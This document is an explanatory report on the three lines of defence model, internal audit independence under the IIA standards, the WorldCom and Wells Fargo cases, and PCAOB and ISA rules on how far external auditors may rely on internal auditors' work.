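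It is also unclear who should draw the map. The IIA favours internal audit, because it sees the whole organisation and has access to the board. Protecht's author, who once built such a map in a second-line job, thinks the second line is better placed because it works more closely with the people who operate the controls. Most organisations haven't got far enough for this choice to matter. In a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company, 60 percent reported that their organisation hadn't started or was at an early stage, and only 9 percent described a mature system. The IIA treats integrated assurance as optional.

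### The charge of false security

The best-known attack on the model came from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. The UK Parliament appointed the commission to examine standards and culture in banking after the scandal over the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the commission wrote that many banks had adopted the three lines system with their regulators' active encouragement, and that it appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" (quoted in Rhizome's *Who’s on first, what’s on second, who’s covering third?*).

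Two cases in Arndorfer and Minto's paper show how this can happen. In one, Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, held unauthorised speculative positions for more than a year before the bank discovered them in 2008. In the second line, the back office and the risk control department repeatedly asked about irregularities in his trades, but he gave untrue answers and nobody challenged them forcefully enough.

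At the Swiss bank UBS, which came close to collapse over US mortgage losses, reports to the top of the bank understated its exposure. Internal audit reviewed the critical trading desk and found control weaknesses, but took months to finish the report.

Arndorfer and Minto draw four weaknesses from cases like these:

- Banks pay the first line for revenue, so its control duties come second.
- Second-line functions may report to the board on paper but deal with senior management every day, and over time they can take on the traders' views.
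- Second-line staff often earn less and have less experience than the people they are supposed to challenge.
- Internal auditors who don't understand the business may audit the wrong things.

Three weak lines can look strong if a board assumes that their mistakes are independent. Suppose each line misses a hidden loss 20 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of cases, or 0.8 percent. Now suppose that half of each line's misses have a common cause, such as a trader's false story that everyone believes. Each line still misses 20 percent of losses, but all three now miss the same loss about 10 percent of the time. A board that assumes 0.8 percent when the true figure is about 10 percent has the false sense of security that the commission described. Splitting the lines into separate departments doesn't help much if they all depend on what the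 trader tells them.

The commission itself wanted to strengthen the model. According to *Risk management and internal audit*, by the Chartered IIA, the profession's body in the UK, the commission blamed blurred lines and the dominance of revenue-earning staff over compliance, risk and audit. It wanted to separate the lines properly, give internal control distinct authority and make particular non-executive directors personally responsible. Daisley, McGuire and colleagues also defend the model in *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, written for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, arguing that its foundations are sound and that banks get "half-baked" results because they adopt it half-heartedly.

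This fits UBS, where a finished audit report might have reached the board in time to matter. It also partly fits Société Générale, where the second line had doubts but lacked the confidence or standing to press them. But if every failure is blamed on half-hearted adoption, no failure can count against the model. Testing it would require comparing banks that apply it thoroughly with similar banks that organise control some other way. Davies and Zhivitskaya describe its effectiveness as untested, and regulators have made such a comparison harder by urging nearly every bank to use it.

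They also object that spreading responsibility for risk across three groups can leave each of them less accountable. A desk head may look less closely at a trade because risk control will see it tomorrow, and risk control may let a doubt pass because an audit is due in the autumn. The IIA replies that the first line always remains responsible for managing its risks, even where the law gives second-line officers a direct route to the board. That rule establishes who is to blame afterwards, but how carefully the desk head reads the trade today probably depends more on her bonus. Arndorfer and Minto suggest making bonuses a small part of traders' pay and withholding them from anyone who fails a control objective.

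### Outsiders as a fourth line

Davies and Zhivitskaya also note that outsiders do little to validate financial firms' controls. To address this in banks and insurers, Arndorfer and Minto had already proposed counting external auditors and financial supervisors as a fourth line. In 2013 the IIA had accepted that outsiders "can be considered as additional lines of defense" but noted that they generally gather less extensive information about risk. Arndorfer and Minto's proposal went further by requiring internal auditors, external auditors and supervisors to meet regularly, share their methods, agree on what to examine, and give each other feedback. It would also let supervisors demand any information that either group of auditors held.

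They mainly argue that each party has information the others need. An external auditor may find a flaw in a bank's controls that the supervisor lacks the staff to look for, and the supervisor may know of a problem that affects the accounts. They cite a survey in which 70 percent of supervisors had access to external audit information but only 50 percent reviewed it in their regular inspections. Some supervisors therefore weren't using information they already had, and calling them a fourth line wouldn't by itself make them use it.

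The fourth line can also fail. In a 2014 survey of audit regulators that Arndorfer and Minto also cite, 27 percent of the inspected audits of systemically important financial institutions fell short in testing internal controls. ACCA adds that external auditors typically see a company once a year and focus on its accounting systems. If the three lines already encourage each group to rely on the next, a fourth may add to the problem by giving them another group to rely on.

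Closer cooperation also has risks, some of which Arndorfer and Minto acknowledge. People may behave differently once they know a supervisor will read their reports. Confidential facts about one bank could reach another, and in some countries an external auditor who passes on a client's secrets has no protection from lawsuits. A supervisor who helps plan a bank's audits may later have to judge them, so Arndorfer and Minto would assign different staff to the two tasks.

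The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the PCAOB's rule that the external auditor's work is not part of a company's own controls. Arndorfer and Minto want outsiders to become an inherent part of the bank's control system while remaining formally outside the bank, but they don't fully explain how one firm can be part of that system and also assess it.

For many years, Switzerland's financial supervisor left on-site examinations of banks to licensed external auditors. The International Monetary Fund found significant weaknesses in the country's supervision and recommended that the supervisor give the auditors more guidance and do some in-depth examinations itself. It also objected to banks paying the auditors who examined them, and proposed that the supervisor pay the auditors instead, from a fund financed by the banks.

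## What makes internal audit independent of management

Internal auditors work as employees or contractors of the company they examine, which pays them just as Swiss banks paid their outside auditors. The profession calls them independent in the sense that they are independent of the managers whose work they test. Whether they are depends on practical matters, such as who can dismiss the chief audit executive and who sets her pay. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect on January 9, 2025, contains the profession's current rules on these matters.

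### Independence and objectivity

The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the internal audit function's ability to do its work without bias. Independence depends on the function's position in the company, while objectivity is an individual auditor's unbiased state of mind.

An internal audit function can be independent of management even if its auditors aren't objective. Suppose the audit team answers to the board and no executive can change its budget, but the auditor who tests supplier payments is married to the person who approves them. An objective auditor can also work in a function that isn't independent, such as one run by a finance chief who deletes her findings from every report so that the board never learns of them.

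An external auditor has to be independent of the whole client, including its board. The accounting firm may not own the client's shares, keep its books or make decisions for its management. An internal auditor cannot meet this standard, whatever her reporting line, because she is employed by the organization she audits.

### Reporting to the board and to an executive

Most chief audit executives report functionally to the board, usually through its audit committee, and administratively to an executive. The board decides what internal audit is for and holds the chief audit executive accountable for its work, while the executive handles matters such as expenses and personnel procedures.

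The IIA considers it leading practice for the chief audit executive to report administratively to the chief executive, but accepts another senior officer if there are suitable safeguards. In many US companies that officer is the chief financial officer. One of the IIA's examples of a possible impairment is a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury department, which the chief financial officer also runs. In a listed company the conflict extends well beyond treasury, because a large share of the audit plan concerns financial reporting and the chief financial officer is responsible for most of what those audits examine.

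The IIA has no authority over directors, so it sets requirements for chief audit executives and lists what boards and senior managers should do as "essential conditions". If a company's structure doesn't support independence, the chief audit executive must document the problem and any safeguards. The IIA also defines "board" broadly enough to cover organisations that don't have one. There, the word can mean the head of the organisation and senior management, in which case reporting to the board provides no independence from management.

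### Hiring, firing and pay

Under the IIA's standards, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, with input from senior management. The power to remove probably matters more than the power to appoint. If a finance chief could dismiss the chief audit executive on his own, he would rarely need to, because the threat would be enough to influence her. If he has to persuade the audit committee first, he must give a reason, and the committee can ask for her side.

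A board can meet this condition by approving the only candidate the chief executive puts forward. The IIA suggests that directors consider reading résumés and joining interviews, but doesn't require either. The condition also covers only the head of internal audit, so executives may still influence the careers of her staff. In companies that use internal audit to prepare people for finance jobs, an auditor may be auditing the person who will decide on her next promotion.

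The board has less control over the chief audit executive's pay than over her dismissal. Senior management is supposed to ask for the board's "input" on her evaluation and pay. The IIA's 2017 standards went further, listing board approval of her pay as an example of functional reporting. Under the current text, an executive who can't fire her may still be able to cut her bonus.

Auditors' independence also depends on how the company calculates their bonuses. The IIA warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on feedback from the managers they audit, the revenue growth of the activity under review, or the number of findings. An auditor paid by the finding could earn more by writing up ten missing signatures than by spending a month on one well-hidden loss. Owning company shares can also compromise independence, because an auditor with many shares may lose money if her findings become public.

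### Budget, audit plan and access

A budget cut can weaken internal audit even if nobody objects to a particular audit. Suppose a company orders every department to cut 15 percent, and a team of 20 auditors loses three. If six of the 20 do Sarbanes-Oxley testing that has to continue, all three must come from the other 14, which reduces the team's other work by about 21 percent.

The board therefore approves the budget, and at least once a year it should discuss with the chief audit executive whether she has enough people with the right skills. If she doesn't, she must explain the consequences. The IIA says a budget cut may impair independence once the function can no longer fulfill its charter. It is hard to tell when this happens, because an executive who wants fewer audits can give the same reasons as one who wants lower costs. Directors would learn more by asking which audits the team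 has dropped.

The chief audit executive also draws up the audit plan, based on the company's risks, and the board approves it. She has to consult executives because they know the business, so they can influence the plan before the board sees it. If the finance chief persuades her that revenue accounting isn't worth auditing until new software arrives, the board may never hear that she considered it. Interference is easier to recognise after the board has approved the plan. If senior management then disagrees with her about an audit's scope or findings in a way that could stop her from doing her job, she must give the board the facts so that it can decide whether to intervene.

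Auditors also need unrestricted access to records, staff and premises. A manager can obstruct an audit by refusing a request or by answering it late, and the IIA counts both as interference. Direct access to the company's systems is better than a right to ask for documents, because an auditor who can search the ledger herself doesn't have to tell the finance department which entries interest her.

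### Private meetings and waiting periods

The IIA advises boards to meet the chief audit executive at least once a year without managers present, and calls quarterly meetings a leading practice. A fixed schedule helps because a special request for a private meeting would alert everyone who saw it that something was wrong.

The IIA advises the chief audit executive to tell senior management about these meetings unless that would be inappropriate, for example because the conversation concerned an executive's misconduct. The exception is necessary, but if she normally tells the chief executive what she discussed, he may guess the reason when she doesn't.

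The IIA presumes that an auditor isn't objective about an activity if she was responsible for it in the previous 12 months. An accountant who ran supplier payments until June and then joined internal audit shouldn't audit them before the following June. If the chief audit executive temporarily runs another department, an independent third party must oversee any assurance work on it during that time and for 12 months afterwards. If she runs it permanently, the company must document the arrangement in the audit charter and find another source of assurance for that department.

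The twelve-month waiting period is a convention, and the IIA acknowledges that the perception of bias may last longer. Someone who spent six years building a payment system will probably still feel protective of it more than a year after leaving. No fixed waiting period applies after internal auditors give advice. The chief audit executive must instead confirm that the advice doesn't impair objectivity and choose the auditors accordingly.

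The 12-month rule covers only an auditor's former job, so it doesn't address the case of an auditor who hopes to join the finance department next year and has a reason to go easy on it now. Section 206 of Sarbanes-Oxley reduces a similar risk in external audits by barring an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm during the preceding year.

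### What the stock exchanges and the law require

The stock exchanges and the law require much less than the IIA does. Dunshee (2026) explains in *IPOs* that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires every listed company to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. The company may outsource the function, but not to its external auditor. NYSE rules also require the audit committee to meet separately with the internal auditors from time to time, but they leave the chief audit executive's pay and dismissal to the company.

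Companies once needed an internal audit function from the day they listed on the NYSE. They now have a year to set one up, and on July 31, 2026 the exchange proposed to give them five. It argues that newly listed companies are still upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff, and that they will build a better function with more time. According to Dunshee, it also argues that the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements protect investors in the meantime, and points out that its rival Nasdaq doesn't require internal audit.

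The argument about Sarbanes-Oxley is weaker because the SEC is also proposing to exempt newly listed companies from attestation for five years. If both changes went through, a company could spend its first five years on the exchange with neither an internal audit function nor an outside opinion on its controls. A form letter published by the SEC as *Letter Type A* warns of "absolutely no independent oversight" of those controls. This is exaggerated, since an outside firm would still audit the financial statements, but only management would report each year on whether the controls work.

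The proposal drew more than 100 comment letters, most of them concerned or opposed, according to CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline*. Many came from internal auditors, who benefit from demand for their services. *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the IIA asked the SEC to reject the change. The IIA's *Request for Extension of the Comment Period* (2026) also objected that the exchange had supplied no evidence for the proposal.

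The SEC has 45 days from official publication to act, or up to 90 if it extends the period, according to Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026). Ninety days would have ended in mid-November, but the SEC can also open longer proceedings within that time. No decision has been found, and the one-year limit applies unless the SEC approves the change.

Nasdaq tried to introduce its own internal audit requirement in February 2013. Wilson Sonsini's *Proposed Nasdaq Rule Would Require an Internal Audit Function* explains that audit committees would also have had to meet periodically with the internal auditors. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change* (2013) lists 42 comment letters, at least 20 of them from chief financial officers. Many letters raised concerns about the effect on companies, particularly smaller ones, according to WilmerHale's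 *NASDAQ Withdraws Internal Audit Proposal*. Cost is a fair objection for a company with a small finance team, but the new auditors would also examine the chief financial officer's work more than any other executive's.

Nasdaq withdrew its proposed internal audit requirement on May 7, 2013, and told its companies that it intended to revise and resubmit it. As of August 2026 it still had no such requirement, although many of its larger companies have an internal audit function, according to Cooley's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period*.

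Section 201 of Sarbanes-Oxley protects the external auditor's independence by barring it from selling internal audit outsourcing to the same client. Before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen audited its accounts and did internal audit work for it. The SEC's rule under Section 201 covers internal audit work on accounting controls, financial systems and financial statements. A firm may still review a client's purely operational matters if the audit committee approves. The NYSE's ban is broader in one respect, because a listed company can't outsource the function to its external auditor at all.

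### WorldCom

Internal audit at WorldCom, a US telephone company, was poorly placed to challenge the finance department. Cynthia Cooper, who led it, reported to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, although she also had a reporting line to the audit committee. Her team mostly audited operations and left the accounts to Arthur Andersen, the external auditor.

Sullivan's staff were recording as investments some of the fees that WorldCom paid other companies to carry its calls. A company deducts an ordinary cost from its profit at once, but spreads the cost of an investment over several years. If it treats $1 billion in fees as an investment and spreads them over ten years, it deducts only $100 million in the first year, overstating that year's pre-tax profit by $900 million.

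In the spring of 2002, Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal audit, and her team began an audit of capital spending and found large transfers with no supporting paperwork. Gene Morse, who was on her team, got into the accounting system with help from the information technology staff and traced the entries. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She went instead to Max Bobbitt, the chairman of the audit committee. About two weeks later the company fired Sullivan, and on June 25 it announced that it had misreported $3.8 billion. Later corrections brought the total to about $11 billion.

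Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team uncovered the fraud at WorldCom even though she reported to the finance chief, who had asked her to postpone the audit. Her success doesn't show that reporting lines matter little, or how often auditors in her position give in, because outsiders usually never hear about an audit that a finance chief succeeds in postponing.

The case also shows how the weak structure could delay the discovery of fraud. The false investment entries had begun more than a year before the team found them, and the team hadn't looked earlier partly because auditing the accounts wasn't its job. Sullivan had no reason to change that. A chief audit executive who answered mainly to the audit committee might have started sooner, although the committee had also been content to leave the accounts to Andersen. Cooper succeeded partly because she could go directly to Bobbitt and Morse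 could see the entries without going through Sullivan.

### Wells Fargo

The bank Wells Fargo had a structure much closer to what the IIA recommends. The chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee and regularly presented to directors. His department's charter covered fraud and whether pay schemes encouraged the right behaviour. Meanwhile, thousands of employees under pressure to meet sales goals engaged in misconduct, including opening millions of accounts without customers' permission.

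The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, brought charges in 2020 against Julian and against Paul McLinko, the audit director responsible for the branches. The agency's acting head found in the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) that both men had recklessly engaged in unsafe or unsound practices.

The most serious findings concerned the audit plan. Julian had raised the sales misconduct in branches at a risk committee meeting in October 2013, after a newspaper reported on it. From 2014 to 2016 the bank rated sales conduct among its highest risks. The OCC accepted that one audit in 2013 gave sufficient coverage, but found that no audit in the next three years covered the misconduct in branches. The department audited telephone and online sales instead. It also monitored the division that ran the branches, but McLinko testified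 that this monitoring couldn't show whether the controls worked.

Only one audit was going to cover sales practices in the branches, and in October 2015 McLinko agreed to remove that topic from its scope. He didn't tell Julian until March 2016. Reports to the audit committee in November and February still described the audit as covering sales practices. In September 2016, when the bank announced settlements over the scandal, Julian wrote that he would like to say his department had tested for such activity, but "I don't think we did".

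The OCC also found that both men failed to pass on what they knew. McLinko argued that there was no point in telling directors and executives what they had already heard. The OCC rejected this because the risk was continuing and nobody had dealt with it. Julian had another chance to do so in 2016, as a non-voting member of a committee that advised on executives' bonuses. The OCC found no evidence that he told the committee about five regulatory criticisms, a consultant's negative report or his own department's poor rating of how the branch division managed the problem. The committee's memo recommended cutting the pay of the division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, by $9,100, or 4 percent.

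The finding on independence concerned McLinko alone. He wrote that he wanted the division's leaders to see his team as "more of a partner" than an auditor. He let Russ Anderson edit a draft audit report, told her about his meetings with the OCC, and promised that she and the head of the division would see no surprises in reports to a board committee. A bank examiner testified that auditors aren't supposed to be partners with the first line, a view that is hard to reconcile with the IIA's description of internal audit as management's "strategic partner". Another examiner said, sensibly, that auditors should be partners of the company but not of the business they are auditing.

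Better reporting lines probably wouldn't have prevented this. The audit committee wanted the work done, and in May 2015 one of the bank's lawyers said Julian was under significant pressure from the committee and the regulators to do it. The audit department itself narrowed the audit, and the committee relied on the department's reports. Directors could have discovered the change by comparing the scope of the finished audit with the plan they had approved.

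The OCC ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million, up from the $2 million and $500,000 in the original charges. Both appealed. In April 2025 the OCC announced that it had settled with them for $100,000 and $50,000 and issued personal cease-and-desist orders against both (OCC, 2025). The settlements ended the appeal, so the court never ruled on the findings. The OCC later settled its case against Russ Anderson for nothing, although it had ordered her to pay $10 million, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

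Julian and McLinko disagreed with the OCC about which standards apply to an internal auditor at a bank, a question the court might have settled. They argued that only the IIA's standards apply, and their expert witnesses thought the two had met the accepted standards. The OCC called the IIA's standards a baseline and relied mainly on its own stricter guidance for banks. The case is therefore better evidence of what a bank regulator expects than of what the profession requires.

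It is also a weak deterrent. The bank paid Julian more than $12 million between 2012 and 2016, and McLinko nearly $3 million. Their final penalties were less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of those sums, respectively. Penalties that small may not deter an auditor who must choose between confronting a powerful division and keeping on good terms with it, although the prospect of five years of litigation might.

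### How often executives put pressure on auditors

Famous cases like WorldCom and Wells Fargo don't show how common such pressure is. For *The Politics of Internal Auditing*, Miller and Rittenberg (2015) surveyed nearly 500 chief audit executives in North America. Fifty-five percent said they had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49 percent said they had been told to stay out of a high-risk area. Thirty-two percent said they had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

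These figures cover whole careers, so they are higher than the risk in any one year. If every respondent had ten years' experience and faced the same chance each year, a yearly chance of about 8 percent would lead 55 percent to receive such an instruction at least once. That is still uncomfortably high, since a chief audit executive who stays at a company for five years would have about a one-in-three chance of facing an attempt to change an important finding.

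The survey doesn't show how often the pressure worked. The 55 percent can include people who refused, as well as some who mistook an honest disagreement about the facts for an order. The survey may also miss many cases, because people who gave in have a reason not to admit it, and a survey of serving chief audit executives can't reach those who lost their jobs for refusing. Management can also get its way by influencing the audit plan, without giving an order about a finding. The survey is more than a decade old, so it can't show whether the current standards have helped.

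### Whether an employee can be independent of an employer

The simplest argument against internal audit's independence is that an internal auditor has only one client. If an accounting firm with 200 clients of equal size loses one, it loses half a percent of its fees, while an internal auditor who falls out with her employer may lose her whole income. Her friends may work there too. Reporting to the board only changes whom she depends on. Directors may also prefer not to hear that a company they oversee is badly run, and the chief executive often sits on the board.

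An auditor can depend on an employer without depending on the person she is examining, so employment alone doesn't rule out independence. Judges rule against the governments that pay them, partly because ministers can't easily dismiss them or cut their salaries. The IIA's conditions on removal and pay give internal auditors similar but much weaker protection. Outside auditors also depend financially on the companies they audit. At WorldCom, Cooper's team of employees exposed the fraud that Arthur Andersen had failed to expose, although Andersen met the formal test of independence.

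Working for the company also gives internal auditors knowledge that outsiders find hard to get. Morse, for example, knew whom to ask for access to the accounting system. But the same familiarity can turn into the kind of partnership McLinko wanted, and a company that wants the full benefit has to accept some of that risk.

An employee can be independent of some people in the company but not of everyone. An auditor who reports to the board has little to fear from the clerk who enters supplier payments or the head of purchasing. She has more to fear from the finance chief if he influences her bonus, and more still from the chief executive. She isn't independent of the board. If a founder holds most of the votes and can replace the directors, reporting to the board gives her little protection against him. She can still test the payment controls objectively, but an investigation of the founder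 needs someone he can't dismiss.

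## When external auditors may rely on internal audit

If an internal auditor has tested the payment approval on 25 days of the year, the accounting firm that audits the company can repeat her test or use her results. Using them saves the company from paying for the same test twice. But investors value the firm's opinion because it comes from outside the company, and the opinion becomes less independent with every employee's test the firm relies on. Bank examiners have to make the same choice, and so would outside evaluators of AI developers.

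Two PCAOB standards apply when external auditors of US listed companies use internal auditors' work. AS 2201 covers the audit of financial controls, and AS 2605 covers the use of internal audit. In general, external auditors may use more of the work when the internal auditors are more competent and objective, and less when the control is riskier.

### Reading, relying and borrowing staff

AS 2605 differs little from the PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*, which first took effect in 1991. At a minimum, an accounting firm can read internal audit's reports or study its flowchart of a new sales system to learn how the company works.

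Reliance goes further, because the firm replaces some of its own tests with ones internal auditors have already finished. If they have tested the control meant to ensure that the accounts include every supplier's bill, the firm can test that control less. If they have counted the stock at several warehouses, the firm can send its own staff to fewer of them.

In direct assistance, internal auditors carry out part of the external audit under the audit firm's direction and supervision. The firm must tell them the purpose of each procedure and which accounting problems might come up, and they must report every significant problem to the firm.

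An external audit firm never has to rely on internal audit. AS 2201 requires it to evaluate how far it will use other people's work, but the firm may decide that checking the internal auditors and their files would take longer than doing the tests itself.

### Judging the internal auditors

The PCAOB defines competence as the understanding and knowledge a person needs to perform the assigned tasks ably, and objectivity as the ability to perform them impartially and with intellectual honesty.

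To judge competence, the firm looks at the internal auditors' education, experience and certificates, at how their superiors assign and supervise them, and at the quality of their files. The files are probably the best evidence, because they can show whether an auditor who passed her exams also notices problems in practice, such as changed bank details on an invoice.

The external audit firm can't observe internal auditors' objectivity directly, so it looks at their circumstances. It asks whether the chief audit executive reports to an officer senior enough to get her findings acted on, whether she has direct access to the audit committee, and whether the committee oversees decisions about her employment. It also asks whether company policy keeps internal auditors away from departments where their relatives hold important jobs, where they recently worked, or where they are scheduled to work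 next (a case the IIA's 12-month rule doesn't cover).

Much of this information comes from the firm's experience in earlier years, a recent outside review of internal audit's quality, and conversations with management. Management has an interest in what the firm concludes, and a finance chief who edits audit findings is unlikely to disclose it. The PCAOB therefore tells firms to consider testing the information, and to test more if they plan to rely more on internal audit. A firm could, for example, compare internal audit's drafts with its final reports and find out from the audit committee's chair who decided the chief audit executive's last bonus.

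Under AS 2201, the external auditor should not use the work of anyone who is low in either competence or objectivity, even if they are strong in the other. This rules out an expert in payment fraud if the finance chief can rewrite her conclusions, and a highly independent newcomer who can't follow the payment software.

AS 2201 also lets the firm use tests by other employees, or by contractors working for management or the audit committee. The PCAOB normally expects internal auditors to be more competent and objective than these people because testing is their main job. The firm can therefore use a finance employee's tests of the payment approval, but it can usually rely on them less than on an internal auditor's tests.

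### Why risk matters

Even an excellent internal audit function can't take over the riskiest tests. Under AS 2605, the firm considers how large the amounts are, how likely a misstatement is, and how much judgement it takes to evaluate the evidence. Checking that a second person approved a payment takes little judgement, but checking that the company has set aside enough money for a lawsuit means evaluating an estimate made by executives who may want higher profits.

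If the amounts are material and either the risk or the degree of judgement is high, the firm must do some of the testing itself, however good internal audit's work is. The PCAOB's examples are accounting estimates and transactions with related parties, such as a company owned by the chief executive's brother. If the amounts are smaller and both the risk and the degree of judgement are low, the firm may decide it doesn't need to test them itself.

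The original examples of low-risk areas included additions to fixed assets, meaning equipment and other long-term investments. WorldCom hid ordinary costs among such additions. The sums were far too large to qualify for the lighter treatment, but the case shows that an account that sounds routine can still carry a high risk of misstatement. An audit firm that rates the risk too low will rely too much on internal audit without breaking any rule about reliance.

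### What the firm must retest and decide for itself

Before using the internal auditors' work, the external audit firm has to check whether they tested the right things, whether their files record what they did and who reviewed it, and whether their conclusions follow from the results. It also checks that the final report agrees with the files, which could expose a finding that someone softened before the report reached the audit committee.

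The firm must then test some of the internal auditor's work itself. It can recheck some of the 25 days she examined, or examine other days. Rechecking the same days shows whether she read the evidence correctly. Examining other days may show that her sample was untypical, which is a real possibility if the finance department knew in advance which days she would pick. If she found no failures in 25 days and the firm finds two in the five days it tests, that is evidence about her work as well as about the control, and the firm should reconsider how much of her other work to use.

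The firm cannot delegate the judgements that determine its opinion. It must decide how high the risks are, whether a misstatement is material, whether the tests were sufficient and whether significant accounting estimates are reasonable. For example, an internal auditor can report that the approver skipped the invoice check on two of the 25 days tested, but the firm must decide whether testing 25 days was enough and whether the fault amounts to a material weakness.

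The firm can share responsibility for its opinion with another independent accounting firm, such as one that audits a foreign subsidiary, but not with internal audit, because internal auditors are not independent of the company. Sole responsibility also gives the firm a reason to be careful about whose work it uses, since it can't blame the internal auditors if the opinion turns out to be wrong.

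### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an external auditor has to test 60 controls and each test takes six hours. Forty of the controls are low risk, 15 are moderate and five are high. Without relying on internal audit, the external auditor needs 360 hours for the tests.

If the firm finds internal audit highly competent and objective, it might retest four of the low-risk controls and five of the moderate ones, and test all five high-risk controls itself. If it doubts internal audit's objectivity, but not enough to reject the work, it might rely only on the low-risk tests and retest ten of those. The numbers are invented, and the PCAOB does not prescribe such proportions.

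| Risk | Controls | Firm tests, strong objectivity | Hours | Firm tests, weaker objectivity | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 4 | 24 | 10 | 60 |
| Moderate | 15 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 90 |
| High | 5 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 14 | 84 | 30 | 180 |

Reliance on a strong function saves 276 hours, and doubts about objectivity reduce that saving by 96 hours. If the firm rated internal audit's objectivity as low, it could use none of the tests and would need the full 360 hours. A company that lets its finance chief set the chief audit executive's bonus may therefore need more external audit hours. These figures exclude the time the firm spends assessing internal audit and reading its files, which might be considerable in the first year. Whether the saving leads to lower fees for companies is a separate, empirical question.

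The smaller sample also catches fewer mistakes. Suppose internal audit has wrongly passed four of the 40 low-risk controls, and that a retest always reveals the mistake. If the firm picks four controls at random, the chance that it misses all four faulty ones is 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37, or about 64 percent. If it picks ten, the chance falls to about 30 percent, but the six extra retests take 36 hours. Whether they are worth the money depends on how much harm the four faulty controls could do together.

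### From "principal evidence" to judgement about risk

A firm that tested only 14 of 60 controls, or 23 percent, would have had trouble in the first years of Section 404. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, from 2004, required the firm's own work to provide the "principal evidence" for its opinion. The PCAOB accepted that this judgement was partly qualitative, so the firm's tests of high-risk controls would have counted for more than their number, but 23 percent is still far from what most people would call principal.

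The first draft of the 2004 standard was even stricter. It sorted controls into those where firms could not use other people's work, those where they could use it to a limited extent, and those with no specific limit. The first group included the controls over closing the books at the end of a period and many of the general controls over computer systems. Companies objected that this approach would be expensive and ignored the quality of their internal auditors. The PCAOB replaced the groups with a list of factors to weigh, such as how easily management could override the control. It kept the principal evidence test and still barred firms from using others' work for walkthroughs or to reduce their own tests of the control environment.

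Several companies wanted internal auditors to do the walkthroughs because they understood the business better than the accounting firm did. The PCAOB disagreed. If the firm's staff knew too little to follow a payment from the clerk's screen to the ledger, it reasoned, they had even more need to do the walkthroughs themselves, because otherwise they couldn't judge anyone else's tests. This seems right, although a firm that has followed the same payments for nine years may learn little in the tenth.

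The PCAOB worried that external auditors might rely too much on internal audit, either by taking too much of their evidence from a very good function or by mistaking a poor function for a good one. A 1991 law already required a similar opinion on controls at large banks, and federal bank regulators told the PCAOB that auditors there tended to rely too heavily on the work of management and others, which made their opinions less independent.

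Three years later, the PCAOB had concluded that these audits brought real benefits but cost more than expected and sometimes took more effort than an effective audit needed. Its *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), now AS 2201, dropped the principal evidence test and tied reliance to the risk of each control. For lower-risk controls, firms could rely on testers with less competence and objectivity, though never a low degree of either. Firms could already use tests by employees outside internal audit when they audited the controls, and the new standard let them use those tests in the financial statement audit too. Walkthroughs were no longer compulsory if the firm achieved the same understanding in another way, and internal auditors may now help with that work under the firm's direct supervision. In its order approving the standard, published in the Federal Register (2007), the SEC credited it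 with "removing unnecessary barriers to using the work of others".

The old test limited total reliance on internal audit, whereas the new rule works mostly control by control. A firm can now have a good reason each time it relies on internal audit and still have examined very little itself. It must still gather sufficient evidence for its opinion, but the PCAOB no longer requires most of that evidence to come from the firm's own work.

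### What inspectors found

The PCAOB inspects accounting firms' audits, including their use of other people's work. IIA Netherlands' *The PCAOB monitors compliance with Auditing Standard No. 5* summarises a PCAOB report on how firms applied the 2007 standard. Inspectors found many cases where firms had used others' work more than the risk of the control justified.

One example was controls over journal entries, which people make directly in the company's ledger. These entries are usually high risk because an executive can order staff to make one without any real payment or sale behind it, as Scott Sullivan did at WorldCom. Controls over them are therefore among the last that an audit firm should rely on the company's own employees to test.

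In some audits, the firm did little or nothing to assess whether the testers were competent for the task, or didn't adequately assess their objectivity. This was a particular problem when the testers came from outside internal audit.

The findings confirm that over-reliance happens but don't show how common it is. The PCAOB chooses many audits for inspection because they look risky, so its findings can't be generalized to all audits. They also don't show that the companies' controls were bad, since an audit firm can rely on a careless test of a control that works.

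Inspections probably also push firms to rely too little on internal audit. A firm that accepts too many of the internal auditors' tests risks a published criticism, but inspectors have little reason to object when a firm repeats tests unnecessarily, since this only increases the company's bill.

### The international standard and the UK ban

Most countries outside the United States use or adapt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Its standard on this subject is ISA 610, *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, which it revised in 2013.

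ISA 610 takes the same basic approach as the PCAOB. The firm keeps sole responsibility, makes all the significant judgements, and relies less on internal audit as the risk and the need for judgement rise. But besides competence and objectivity, ISA 610 requires internal audit to follow a systematic and disciplined approach, including quality control. A firm applying AS 2605 considers audit programmes, supervision and files as part of competence. The separate condition in ISA 610 means that a firm can't use the work of capable, impartial people who check payments only when they have time and keep no proper records.

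ISA 610 also requires the firm to reperform some of the internal auditors' work. It keeps something like the limit on total reliance that the PCAOB gave up, because the firm must consider whether all its planned reliance, taken together, would still leave it sufficiently involved in the audit. "Sufficiently" is as hard to measure as "principal" was, but a firm planning to test only 14 of 60 controls itself would have to explain why that was enough.

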